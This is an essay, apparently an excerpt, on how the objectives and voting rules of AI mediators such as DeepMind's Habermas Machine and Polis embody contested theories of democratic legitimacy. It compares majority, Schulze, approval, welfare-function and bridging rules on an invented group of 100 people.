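# Training objectives of AI mediators as implicit theories of legitimacy

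## What an AI mediator does and where its objective enters

An AI mediator takes a group's written opinions or votes and writes or selects a statement on the group's behalf. It could write many statements for the same group, so it needs a rule for what counts as a good one. Does choosing that rule commit the mediator's makers to a contested view of what makes a collective decision legitimate? If every rule carries such a view, who is entitled to choose the rule?

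Participants' opinions can leave an AI mediator room to choose between different group statements. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked people in the UK whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One participant wanted lower limits in built-up areas, better enforcement there, and no change elsewhere. Another wanted lower limits in general, to save fuel and lives and reduce pollution. A third thought the limits were mostly fine and liked the reductions near schools. For all three, the system wrote that current limits are appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter where there are many pedestrians, and that people need more education about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. This statement is sensible, but it proposes no lower limits, although two of the three participants had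 asked for them on at least some roads. A statement proposing lower limits in towns and no change elsewhere would have been about as faithful to what they wrote, and the opinions alone don't determine which of the two represents the group.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 UK residents. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Participants never talk to one another. The system is modeled on the caucus mediator, who meets each party in private and then makes a proposal to all of them.

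A round covers one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and lasts about fifteen minutes. Groups usually have five members. Each member gets five minutes to write a private paragraph, which averages 65 words and usually gives a position and a reason for it. These paragraphs go to the generator, a version of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla, which writes sixteen candidate group statements, each based on all the opinions.

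A second, much smaller model evaluates the sixteen candidate texts, and no person reads them. This model, the agreement predictor (the papers call it a reward model), takes one participant's opinion and one candidate text and returns a number estimating how much that participant would agree with it. Five people and sixteen candidates give eighty numbers. The system converts these into a predicted ranking for each person, uses the rankings as ballots in a simulated election under the Schulze method, a voting rule for ranked ballots, and outputs the winner.

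The system repeats the whole procedure to give the participants several statements to compare. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, put the number at four, each the winner of its own simulated election. On that account, the four are drawn from 64 candidates in total. The participants then rate how strongly they endorse each statement and, separately, the quality of its argument. They also rank the statements, and the Schulze method again picks a winner, this time from real ballots.

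Each participant then writes a private critique of the winner. The generator uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write revised candidates, which go through the same simulated election and human vote. Finally, the participants choose between the first winner and the revised one. They chose the revised statement in 64 to 68% of cases, depending on the cohort. People might prefer a text simply because they have put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran an experiment in which everybody wrote critiques but only some of the revised statements drew on them. Participants ranked the statements that drew on critiques higher, which suggests that the critiques add information that the opinions lacked.

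### Four places where an objective enters

An objective is the quantity or condition that developers use to train a mediator, or that the mediator uses to select its output. The Habermas Machine has more than one, since standards for a good statement enter its design in four places: the data for the generator, the target of the agreement predictor, the selection rule, and the measure developers use to judge the system's success.

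The generator's training data covered 1,630 questions and paired the opinions and critiques of earlier groups with group statements that participants had rated as high in quality. In the 2022 predecessor, Bakker and colleagues kept statements with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7 and deliberately ignored the agreement ratings, so that the generator would write well but still produce candidates that took a variety of stances. The standard here is therefore what participants considered good argument, whether or not they shared the conclusion. This limits every later step, because a statement that the generator never writes cannot win any election. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the original machine avoided exact duplicates but had no special mechanism to make the sixteen candidates diverse or representative.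 They compare this to giving voters a fair count and a clear ballot paper with nobody on it who represents them. Other designs give the writing to someone else. HABERMOLT, a public platform described by Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) in *HABERMOLT*, keeps the Schulze method but has AI agents, each acting for one user, write and rank the candidate statements.

The agreement predictor has a different target, namely what an individual would prefer. Its developers took the rankings that participants had given and broke them up into pairs: this person put statement s above statement t. They then fitted a standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(s) is the score that the predictor gives to s for a certain person, the model sets the probability that this person prefers s to t at

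P(s over t) = e^r(s) / (e^r(s) + e^r(t)).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Only the difference between two scores counts in this formula. Add 5 to every score for one person and each probability stays as it was. The scores therefore put the statements in order for that person, but the formula gives no level above which she would actually accept one, and the candidate at the top of her predicted ranking may just be the one she dislikes least. (The developers added a secondary training signal from the quality ratings, so argument quality has some influence here as well.)

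Tessler and colleagues note that a participant may endorse a group statement because it gives a fair account of the discussion, not because it matches her own view. If developers had asked specifically about fairness, about agreement with her own view, or about whether she could live with the text, they would have trained a different predictor in each case. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues also warn that the predictor may wrongly predict the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or who struggle to put their views into words. The simulated election would then record votes that these people would not have cast.

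Unlike the two models, the selection rule takes the group as a whole into account. It is the formula or voting rule that turns individual agreement into one chosen statement. In most of their results, Bakker and colleagues selected the candidate with the highest average predicted agreement; two years later, the same laboratory used the Schulze method with a similar generator and predictor. Tessler and colleagues call this component a "transparent lever" and say it could be set to amplify minority voices. Chooi and colleagues are less comfortable with how much depends on it. They observe that the Habermas Machine leaves the choice of statement to a voting rule, and that what it would mean for this rule to find common ground "is not well-defined". They define this mathematically and replace the Schulze method with another rule.

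Finally, developers need a measure of whether the mediator works, and this measure is also an objective, because they use it to decide which designs to keep. In the main result reported in *Science*, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were fellow participants, not professionals, who had some training and were promised a bonus for each winning statement. Another measure is "group agreement", the share of the group on one side of a question minus the share on the other. A group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average after mediation, and in the first cohort the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Scores did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

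The result would have been less striking on a different measure. The 155 outside judges who compared the machine's statements with the human ones found the machine's clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a single statement and similarly found that no method came first both in how well the statement represented the participants and in how usable it was for a policymaker. Their evidence is thin, because they used language models as judges and studied only ten deliberations, but their finding is unsurprising.

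The political theorist Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine's design puts too much weight on the desirability of agreement. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They say that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse one that records a settled disagreement. This reply seems right about the endorsement ratings, but it does not address the group agreement score, which rises only when people move to the same side of the question and would reach its maximum even if deliberation led everyone to the same mistaken view.

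### Why "training objective" is a loose phrase

The generator learned to imitate well-written statements, and the predictor learned the preferences of individuals. Neither learned to maximise a group's endorsement, which enters only after training, when a formula picks one of sixteen texts. Yet people who write about these systems, including their developers, tend to describe the mediator as if it had been trained on its goal. The *Science* paper, for example, describes the machine as "trained only to produce group opinion statements that maximized endorsement", which is not literally true.

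Anyone who runs the system can therefore give the mediator a different aim by replacing the formula, without retraining either of the two models. Bakker and colleagues chose this arrangement partly so that they could change the formula at deployment, and they varied it at random while collecting training data so that the system would work with more than one.

Much of the machine's performance appears to come from selection. In 2022 the full system clearly beat a version with the same kind of generator but no final ranking step, and Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements that groups endorsed. But these tests remove the predictor and the formula together, so they show that selecting statements by predicted agreement helps, without showing whether the choice of formula makes much difference.

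The line between training and selection is also a little blurred. In the 2022 work, after the first iteration, participants rated only candidates that had ranked first under one formula or another, and the next generator learned from the best-rated of these, so earlier selections influenced later training. A developer could also train a generator directly on a group score by reinforcement learning. In that case "training objective" would be accurate, and changing the objective would require a new round of training. The word "objective" covers both selection and direct training.

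### Legitimacy, and the belief in it

A rule for choosing statements matters mainly because people may act on them. Tessler and colleagues present the machine's outputs as proposals that participants are free to reject, but the possible uses they list include citizens' assemblies, party platforms and the wording of legislation. In such settings, some people will eventually have to put up with a text they disagree with. This raises the question of whether they have any reason to accept it other than being outnumbered.

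A collective decision is legitimate when it has a rightful claim on those who disagree with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes legitimacy as a virtue of political institutions and of the decisions about laws, policies and candidates that people make within them. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* ties it more closely to rulers, as their standing to exercise authority and power. In both senses, to call a decision legitimate is to make a normative claim about what people owe it.

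Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or procedure is rightful. Surveys can measure this belief but cannot settle whether it is correct, since a contented public may back a rigged vote and a sore loser may reject an honest one. In surveys about the Habermas Machine, participants mostly felt that they had had an impact on the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These results are encouraging, but they are evidence about perceived legitimacy, which is easy to confuse with legitimacy itself. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say that distrust of algorithms can undermine the legitimacy of a deliberation, and that the opacity of language models can also undermine it by clashing with democratic norms of transparency. Distrust lowers perceived legitimacy more or less by definition. Whether it lowers legitimacy itself depends on whether the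 distrust is justified, unless one believes, as some people do, that acceptance is part of what makes a decision legitimate. The objection to opacity is about the process, so it would apply even if every participant were happy.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision legitimate. On a procedural view, legitimacy depends on how people reached the decision. If a town chooses between two plans by tossing a fair coin, the losers may have no complaint, because both camps had an equal chance. On an outcome view, legitimacy depends on whether the decision itself is just, serves people well, or is something each of them could accept, so a fair toss would not legitimize a ruinous plan. Many theories combine the two, for instance by valuing a procedure because it tends to produce good decisions. The developers of the Habermas Machine also appeal to both. They call it fair on procedural grounds,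 because every participant's vote has equal weight in the simulated election, and add a point about outcomes, that the resulting statements take up the minority's critiques.

Much of the thinking around AI mediators draws on deliberative democracy, the theory that collective decisions are legitimate when they rest on public argument and reasoning among free and equal citizens. Its proponents contrast it with the idea that democracy only adds up people's existing preferences. Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, gave one of the theory's best-known formulations, in which outcomes are legitimate if and only if free and equal people could agree to them after reasoning together. The "could" is important because real people seldom all agree. According to an essay at openDemocracy, deliberation aims at terms that all citizens can accept even while they still disagree, rather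 than at consensus for its own sake. The theory has inspired citizens' assemblies, in which a small group chosen by lot discusses a public question at length. The Habermas Machine uses the theory's vocabulary, but its participants don't talk to each other, and Palomo Hernández criticizes the design for having people take part alone and in private.

The theory was also there from the start, since Bakker and colleagues themselves raised the "source of legitimacy" of what a language model writes. They wrote that other systems ground their text in external sources that people generally accept as truthful and unbiased, whereas theirs aimed at statements that would produce agreement in a specific group.

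### A group of 100

An invented example lets us compare rules without arguing about any model's accuracy. A group of 100 people has to put forward one statement on a question that divides it. The members fall into three clusters, or sets of people who vote or write alike. Cluster A has 55 people, B has 30 and C has 15. A mediator has written five candidate statements, S1 to S5. Everyone has honestly rated every candidate from 0 (complete rejection) to 10 (complete endorsement), and members of the same cluster gave each candidate the same rating.

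| Statement | Cluster A (55 people) | Cluster B (30 people) | Cluster C (15 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| S2 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| S3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| S4 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| S5 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Cluster A strongly supports S1, but cluster C rejects it outright. Cluster C strongly favors S5, which has little appeal for the other 85 people. Nobody is enthusiastic about S3, and nobody objects to it much. S2 suits A and B fairly well and C poorly, though C prefers it to S1. These ratings come from the people themselves, so prediction error plays no part in the problem of deciding which statement represents the group.

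## Endorsement objectives: the majority, the average and the most opposed

Tessler and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine as aiming, roughly, for the statement that the group endorses most. In a group of 100 people, each statement has 100 degrees of endorsement, so "most endorsed" has no definite meaning until somebody decides how to combine them. In the example, more than half of the group likes S1 best, S2 has the highest average rating, and even the people who like S3 least give it a 6. Each of the three could accurately be called the most endorsed statement.

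### Head-to-head majorities and the Schulze method

The Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, starts by comparing statements two at a time. In the group of 100, S1 beats S2, S3 and S4 by 55 to 45, because all of cluster A puts it first. It beats S5 by 85 to 15, since cluster B also slightly prefers it. Social choice theorists call a statement that wins all of these comparisons a Condorcet winner. S1 wins even though 15 people reject it outright and another 30 rate it 3 out of 10. The method uses only the order of each person's ratings, so S1 would still win if clusters B and C both gave it 0.

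Some groups have no Condorcet winner. Suppose 40 people rank three statements in the order X, Y, Z, another 35 rank them Y, Z, X, and the remaining 25 rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y by 65 to 35, Y beats Z by 75 to 25, and Z beats X by 60 to 40. Every statement loses to another, even though each person's own ranking is consistent.

The Schulze method resolves such circles by comparing chains of victories. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) defines the strength of a chain as that of its weakest link. One statement ranks above another if the strongest chain from it to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. X's direct victory over Y has 65 supporters. The only chain from Y back to X runs through Z, with links of 75 and 60, so its strength is 60 and X ranks above Y. X also ranks above Z, because the chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of 65, while Z's direct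 victory over X has a strength of only 60. X wins, and the method in effect sets aside the smallest of the three majorities, the 60 people who prefer Z to X. Schulze thinks a good method should overrule as few voters as possible. By his count, more than 200 organizations now use his method, including the Debian software project.

The Schulze method always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, as *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) shows, so the chains make no difference in that case. S1 therefore wins in the group of 100.

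Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting method in which similar statements would not split the vote, a property social choice theorists call independence of clones. A language model that writes sixteen candidates for the same group will probably write some that are nearly identical. Suppose the generator had produced two versions of S1, and 28 members of cluster A preferred one while 27 preferred the other. If everyone voted only for their favorite, S4 would win with cluster B's 30 votes, although cluster A rates it 1 out of 10. Under the Schulze method, a version of S1 still wins, because both versions beat S4 by 55 to 45.

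Chooi and colleagues doubt that independence of clones helps a group find common ground. In their example, a language model writes 99 neutral statements that everyone regards as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins, and the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one would. This seems to be an objection to majority rule more than to independence of clones, since the insult would also beat a single neutral statement in a straight vote. Their other point is more worrying in practice, because the property protects against vote-splitting only when every voter treats the similar statements alike. Near-copies that people rank slightly differently can still affect the result unpredictably.

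### The case for the majority

Majority rule has a famous formal defense in May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). The paper considers a group whose members each vote for one of two options, and a rule that turns their votes into a decision for one option or a tie. May placed four conditions on such a rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out. Universal domain requires a result for every possible combination of votes. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same when members trade votes. Neutrality requires the result to reverse when every member switches to the other option, so that the rule favors neither. Positive responsiveness requires an option that was tied or winning to win after some members switch to it and nobody else changes their vote. May proved that majority rule is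 the only rule that meets all four conditions.

In a group of 100, anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side can affect the result. Suppose the vote is 50 to 50 and everybody switches sides. The numbers haven't changed, so anonymity requires the same result, but neutrality requires the opposite one. Only a tie satisfies both. If one person then changes her vote, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win for the option she joins, and further switches to that option cannot undo the win.

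Other familiar rules each break one of the conditions. Counting homeowners' votes double on a question about speed limits violates anonymity. Keeping the present limits unless two thirds of the group want a change violates neutrality, but that may be reasonable if there is a good case for presuming in favor of the present limits. Juries work with a presumption of this kind.

May's theorem concerns only two options, although Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, note that people cite it as a general argument for majority rule. They extend it to many options where each person casts one vote, and find that the only rule meeting May's conditions is then plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins. Plurality rule would have elected S4 when cluster A split its vote. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin derive majority rule for more than two options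 from a longer list of conditions, including that nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. Their result holds only for kinds of preferences for which some rule can meet all the conditions, which excludes circles like the one among X, Y and Z.

The voters in May's theorem also can't express how strongly they prefer an option. Averaging ratings treats all people alike and all statements alike, as majority rule does, so anonymity and neutrality give no reason to prefer the majority to the average. The theorem shows how to combine votes, but a mediator's developers still need a reason to use votes or rankings instead of ratings.

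Equal respect is one such reason. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority decision as a way of respecting people who disagree in good faith, because it gives each person's view as much weight as possible without letting it outweigh anyone else's. The philosopher Thomas Christiano adds that people should be able to see that a procedure treats them as equals. A show of hands meets this standard well. The Habermas Machine's simulated election meets it less well, because participants cannot see the ballots that the agreement predictor fills in for them. Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing people the predicted ballots during the deliberation so that they can correct them. The participants' own vote comes closer to Christiano's standard.

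A different argument, also from Condorcet, concerns the quality of the decision. Suppose a question has a right answer and each person independently has the same chance, above 50%, of getting it right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one person, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each of five people is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time. Private writing may help keep the judgments of a Habermas Machine group independent, since members cannot simply follow whoever speaks first. But one predictor fills in all the simulated ballots, so its mistakes may affect several of them at once. The argument also applies poorly to disagreements about values, which many of the questions given to AI mediators involve.

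### People who always lose

Equal respect on each question can produce very unequal results over many questions. If the same 55 people out of 100 vote together every time, they always get their favorite statement and the other 45 never do. This problem was central to the legal scholar Lani Guinier's criticism of winner-take-all elections in the United States. She thought majority rule was fair when majorities shift, because today's losers can expect to win sometimes.

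Chooi and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI mediators and call the Schulze method "inherently majoritarian". If more than half of the voters rank certain statements above all the rest, one of those statements always wins. So if 51 of 100 people share a favorite, it wins however strongly the other 49 object. They would instead give each coalition a veto in proportion to its size.

Defenders of the majority can reply that fixed majorities hardly had time to form in DeepMind's experiments, where a group answered three questions in about an hour. The objection is more serious for a standing assembly or a political party. Even there, the group could balance results across questions or exempt some matters from majority rule, and still decide the rest by majority vote. Christiano himself counts persistent minorities among the limits on democracy's authority. The average would not obviously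 help those who lose most either, because it picks S2, which cluster C rates only 2 out of 10.

There is also an empirical reply, which comes from Tessler and colleagues. They divided each group into a majority and a minority by members' initial answers to the question, represented the opinions and the winning statement as numerical vectors, and estimated how much each side's opinions contributed to the statement. According to their 2026 paper, the first statements reflected the two sides roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave the minority more weight than its share of the group. The generator is probably responsible for much of this, since it writes every candidate from everybody's opinions and the Schulze method only chooses among them. Chooi and colleagues answer that minorities had this influence on average across the experiments, which doesn't guarantee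 it to a particular minority in a particular group. They are right, because in the group of 100, a mediator that has written S1 will choose it.

### Counting approvals

Counting approvals keeps the principle of one person, one vote, but lets each person approve of as many statements as she likes. The statement acceptable to the most people wins, even if it is few people's first choice. This suits the view that a decision gets its legitimacy from consent.

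The winner depends on the lowest rating that counts as approval, and S1, S2 and S3 each win at a different threshold. With a threshold of 6, S3 wins because all 100 people approve of it, compared with 85 for S2 and 55 for S1. At 7, nobody approves of S3, and S2 wins with 85. At 8, S2 loses the approval of cluster A, and S1 wins with 55.

Labels on a rating scale can make one cutoff for approval look natural. Bakker and colleagues counted a statement as having unanimous support if every participant at least somewhat agreed with it. By this measure, at least one of their system's statements had unanimous support in 40.8% of the rounds in which participants had started on different sides. A stricter cutoff would presumably have given a lower figure. For approvals to count equally, the cutoff also has to mean the same thing for each person, but some people "somewhat agree" out of politeness.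 If an agreement predictor has learned only from comparisons, its training doesn't provide a cutoff.

### From the average to the lowest rating

Bakker and colleagues combined numbers instead of votes. They took a family of formulas from welfare economics, in which a social welfare function turns the well-being of individuals into a single figure for the group. If u_1 to u_n stand for the n participants' predicted agreement with a statement, its score is

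W_α = [(u_1^(1−α) + … + u_n^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)) for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1,

W_1 = (u_1 × … × u_n)^(1/n) for α = 1.

Bakker and colleagues describe this as the only family of welfare functions that satisfies six desirable axioms. α measures aversion to inequality. When α is 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary average, and a small improvement counts the same whoever receives it. Members of cluster A rate S2 at 7 and members of cluster C rate it at 2. When α is 1, a small improvement for somebody in C therefore counts 3.5 times as much as the same improvement for somebody in A, and when α is 2, about 12 times as much. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest rating in the group.

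S2 has the highest average rating, at 6.55 against 6.40 for S1. When α is 1, the formula multiplies all 100 ratings and takes the hundredth root, and S2 wins with 6.04 against 6.00 for S3. S1 scores 0 because a single rating of 0 makes the product 0. If the score is the lowest rating, S3 wins with 6.

| Rule | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head contests won | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | S1 |
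| Approvals, from a rating of 6 | 55 | 85 | 100 | 30 | 15 | S3 |
| Approvals, from a rating of 7 | 55 | 85 | 0 | 30 | 15 | S2 |
| Average (α = 0) | 6.40 | 6.55 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 3.20 | S2 |
| Product (α = 1) | 0 | 6.04 | 6.00 | 2.35 | 2.55 | S2 |
| Lowest rating (α = ∞) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | S3 |

S3 overtakes S2 when α reaches about 1.06. It is hard to imagine an argument that would settle whether a group's aversion to inequality should be 1.0 or 1.1, yet the winner here depends on it. (Real groups may be less sensitive, since Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between welfare functions when they compared them with participants.)

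The case for the average is utilitarian. A good decision gives people as much total satisfaction as possible, with everyone's satisfaction counting equally. Majority rule achieves this when everyone has the same amount at stake. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey showed that, when stakes differ, weighting each person's vote by what she stands to gain or lose maximizes the total. In the contest between S1 and S2, a member of cluster A loses 3 points if S2 wins, while a member of B gains 5 and a member of C gains 2. The 55 votes for S1 then carry a weight of 165, and the 45 votes for S2 carry a weight of 180. S2 wins, as it does on the average, because the weights reflect cluster B's strong preference for it, which an unweighted count ignores.

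A supporter of majority rule might say that strong feelings should influence a group through arguments, and that nobody's vote should count for more because they mind losing more. The Habermas Machine allows this kind of influence, because participants can explain in their critiques why an issue matters so much to them. But explanations don't help much if the same 55 people still outvote the others at the end.

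Maximizing the product of ratings comes from John Nash's bargaining theory, in which the parties should choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, each measured from what that party would have without a deal. This would suit a group that thinks of its statement as a negotiated settlement. But a rating scale has no point that stands for having no statement. A person who rates a statement 0 may think it better than no statement or much worse, and the product rule gives her an absolute veto in both cases.

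### Comparing one person's 7 with another's

Averaging ratings requires assuming that a point means the same for everyone. Suppose the members of cluster B are cautious and use only the lower half of the scale, giving S1 1.5 instead of 3, S2 4 instead of 8, and so on. They feel just as strongly as before. They also rank the statements in the same order, so the head-to-head results don't change. But the average for S2 falls to 5.35 and that for S1 only to 5.95, so S1 now wins on averages.

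Many economists once thought that such comparisons between people made no sense. Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, wrote that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". The comparisons a mediator needs depend on its rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. To add up people's ratings, it has to compare the sizes of their gains and losses, such as B's 5 points against A's 3. To find the person with the lowest rating, it has to compare levels, so that one person's 2 is worse than another's 3. For values of α between 0 and 1, the formula matches prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. This requires both kinds of comparison and a zero that everyone shares. Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that preferences were numerical and comparable between participants.

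Their training method gives this assumption little support. Participants rated statements from 1 to 7, but the predictor learned only which statement in a pair a person preferred. A 7 against a 6 therefore counted the same in training as a 7 against a 1. As with the Bradley–Terry model in the later system, adding a constant to all of one person's scores leaves her predicted choices unchanged. The constant changes every statement's average by the same amount, so the same statement still has the highest average. But it may change which statement wins under the product or the lowest rating, or which person looks most opposed. Even the difference between two of a person's scores mainly reflects how reliably she would choose one text over the other, and she may reliably prefer a text for its slightly better wording while caring very little about it.

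Comparing ratings also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Tessler and colleagues mention this danger in their 2026 paper, which calls the comparability of preferences a "questionable assumption". In the group of 100, the members of cluster A need only lower their rating of S2 from 7 to 6. Its average then falls to 6.00, and their favorite, S1, wins with 6.40. If the 15 members of cluster C instead rate S2 at 0 and S3 at 10, S3 rises to 6.60, ahead of every other statement, and they get a text that they honestly rate 6 instead of one they rate 2. In the system of Bakker and colleagues, people would have to exaggerate through the opinions they write. They could easily try this, though the effect is harder to calculate, and the system may reward people who write forcefully whether or not they mean to exaggerate.

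Because the Habermas Machine moved from welfare functions to rankings, people no longer gain by overstating how much they like a statement. They may still gain by submitting a false ranking. According to a theorem of Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, this is true of any non-dictatorial rule that accepts all possible rankings, always names a single winner, and allows at least three options to win.

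Rankings also have a drawback. Arrow proved that no method for combining rankings of three or more options meets five conditions that all look reasonable. The Schulze method violates the condition that the group's preference between two statements should depend only on how people rank those two. With X, Y and Z all on the ballot, X wins. If the generator had never written Y, Z would have beaten X by 60 to 40, even though everyone would still rank X and Z in the same order. Developers can meet all five conditions if they allow the right comparisons between people's ratings, but so far the evidence from predicted ratings gives them little reason to trust ratings enough to do so.

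### Is the worst-off rule Rawlsian?

Bakker and colleagues call the rule that maximizes the lowest rating "Rawlsian", after the political philosopher John Rawls's difference principle. Under that principle, social and economic inequalities are just only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Rawls measured advantage in primary goods rather than welfare. Primary goods are things, such as rights, opportunities and income, that people have reason to want whatever their plans in life. Rawls also meant the principle for society's basic institutions, which shape people's prospects over a whole life, and never proposed using it to settle each question separately.

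Agreement with a text is a very different measure. Suppose a group discusses rent control, and the person most opposed to every version of it is a landlord who owns half the street. The worst-off rule treats him as the group's worst-off member and looks for the statement he minds least. By Rawls's measure he is probably the best-off person in the room, and the difference principle might well favor the statement he likes least. The rule has the mathematical form of Rawls's principle but lacks its reason for giving somebody priority. Having the fewest resources plausibly gives a person a special claim on the others, and disagreeing most strongly does not. (The label "utilitarian" is loose for a similar reason, since people's agreement with a statement may have little to do with how it affects their lives.)

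The worst-off rule looks better as a test of whether everybody can accept a decision, which makes it resemble Cohen's test of what free and equal people could agree to. Rawls's later account of legitimacy, which requires constitutional essentials that citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse, is also closer to such a test than his difference principle is. S3 seems a good choice by this standard, since nobody rates it below 6. But Cohen and Rawls both ask what people could accept under conditions of equality and reasonableness. The worst-off rule uses the lowest rating whatever the reason for it, so a person who refuses every compromise has as much influence as one with a serious grievance.

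The rule can also give one person a great deal of power. If a single member of cluster A rated S3 at 1, S3's score would drop to 1, and S2 and S5 would tie for first place with 2, although 85 people rate S5 at 2 and only 15 rate S2 that low. Rawls preferred a version of his principle that breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on. That version would choose S2, but the group would still have lost S3 because of one rating. When a model predicts the ratings, that rating may be wrong, since the lowest of 100 predictions is more likely than most to be a mistake.

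## Bridging: agreement across clusters of opinion

Like the worst-off rule, bridging protects minorities, but it measures approval by cluster instead of by individual, and favors statements that people approve of across clusters that usually disagree. If one member of cluster A turned against S3, approval in that cluster would fall from 100% to 98%, and S3's bridging score would barely drop.

Bridging is older than AI mediators. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) traces its first use to YourView, an Australian policy forum, in 2012. Participants gained credibility when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments.

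### Trust across divides, and approval as a proxy

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define bridging by its effects. Any system that directs people's attention, from a social media feed to a human facilitator, counts as bridging to the extent that it increases understanding and trust between people on different sides of a divide, so that they have room to cooperate, deliberate or argue productively. Understanding and trust can grow without anyone changing their mind or moving to the center, for example when people discover that their opponents' beliefs are closer to their own than they had assumed.

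A mediator that picks one of sixteen candidate texts cannot measure how each would affect trust. Developers therefore use a proxy that Ovadya and Thorburn call diverse approval, in which people who would normally disagree all approve of the same item. They consider it promising but heuristic, meaning that people think it contributes to trust but have not shown that it does. A platform might instead ask its users how warmly they feel toward the main political parties, from 0 to 100, and favor whatever narrows the gap between the ratings. Some research suggests that another plausible-sounding approach, showing people more content from the other side, can make relations worse.

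Content can win approval from every political camp without building trust between them. Puppy videos, for example, do nothing for political debate. Conversely, a statement that lays out a disagreement accurately may help people understand each other even if many of them would not vote for it. Parts of the goal itself can also conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study of an intervention that reduced hostility between partisans but increased support for partisan violence, and someone would have to decide whether that was an improvement. Working systems mostly don't address this problem because they select by approval.

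### Polis: multiplying approval across clusters

Polis is an open-source website for consulting large groups. Participants write short comments and vote to agree, disagree or pass on the comments of others. The software finds clusters of participants from their votes, without processing the wording of the comments (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). It codes each vote as +1, −1 or 0, fills in missing votes with the comment's average, and leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. It then compresses the votes into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into clusters. It tries every number of clusters from two to five and keeps the one for which people are most similar to those in their own cluster and least similar to those in the others.

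For each cluster g and comment c, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees:

P(g, c) = (1 + number in g who agreed with c) / (2 + number in g who voted on c).

The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half before anybody has voted and stop a few early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. The comment's score is the product of the estimates for all clusters:

C(c) = P(g_1, c) × P(g_2, c) × …

Small and colleagues call the product of the clusters' agreement rates group-aware consensus, though the name group-informed consensus is also common. With two clusters of equal size, a comment with 90% agreement in one and 10% in the other scores 0.09, while a comment with 50% agreement in each scores 0.25, although half of all participants agree with each comment.

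The product lets high agreement in one cluster make up for lower agreement in another. Agreement of 95% in one cluster and 50% in the other gives about 0.48, more than the roughly 0.42 from 65% in both. This is again the product rule from bargaining theory, with clusters in place of people.

The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan in 2015, where facilitators invited Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and the general public to discuss how to regulate Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 participants and 98 comments remained after moderation and the seven-vote minimum. The participants fell into a cluster that favored Uber and one that opposed it, but both supported fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance for drivers. Wording mattered a good deal, since the cluster opposed to Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but accepted that taxi services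 could improve. A generator could search for such rewordings automatically, though criticizing drivers' manners is not quite the same as saying that the service could improve.

### The lowest approval rate: Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya and colleagues used a simpler formula in a much harder setting. From April to July 2024 they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organizations, to find statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could make together. If a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s, the statement's score is

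a_min(s) = the lowest value of a(s, G) across all groups G.

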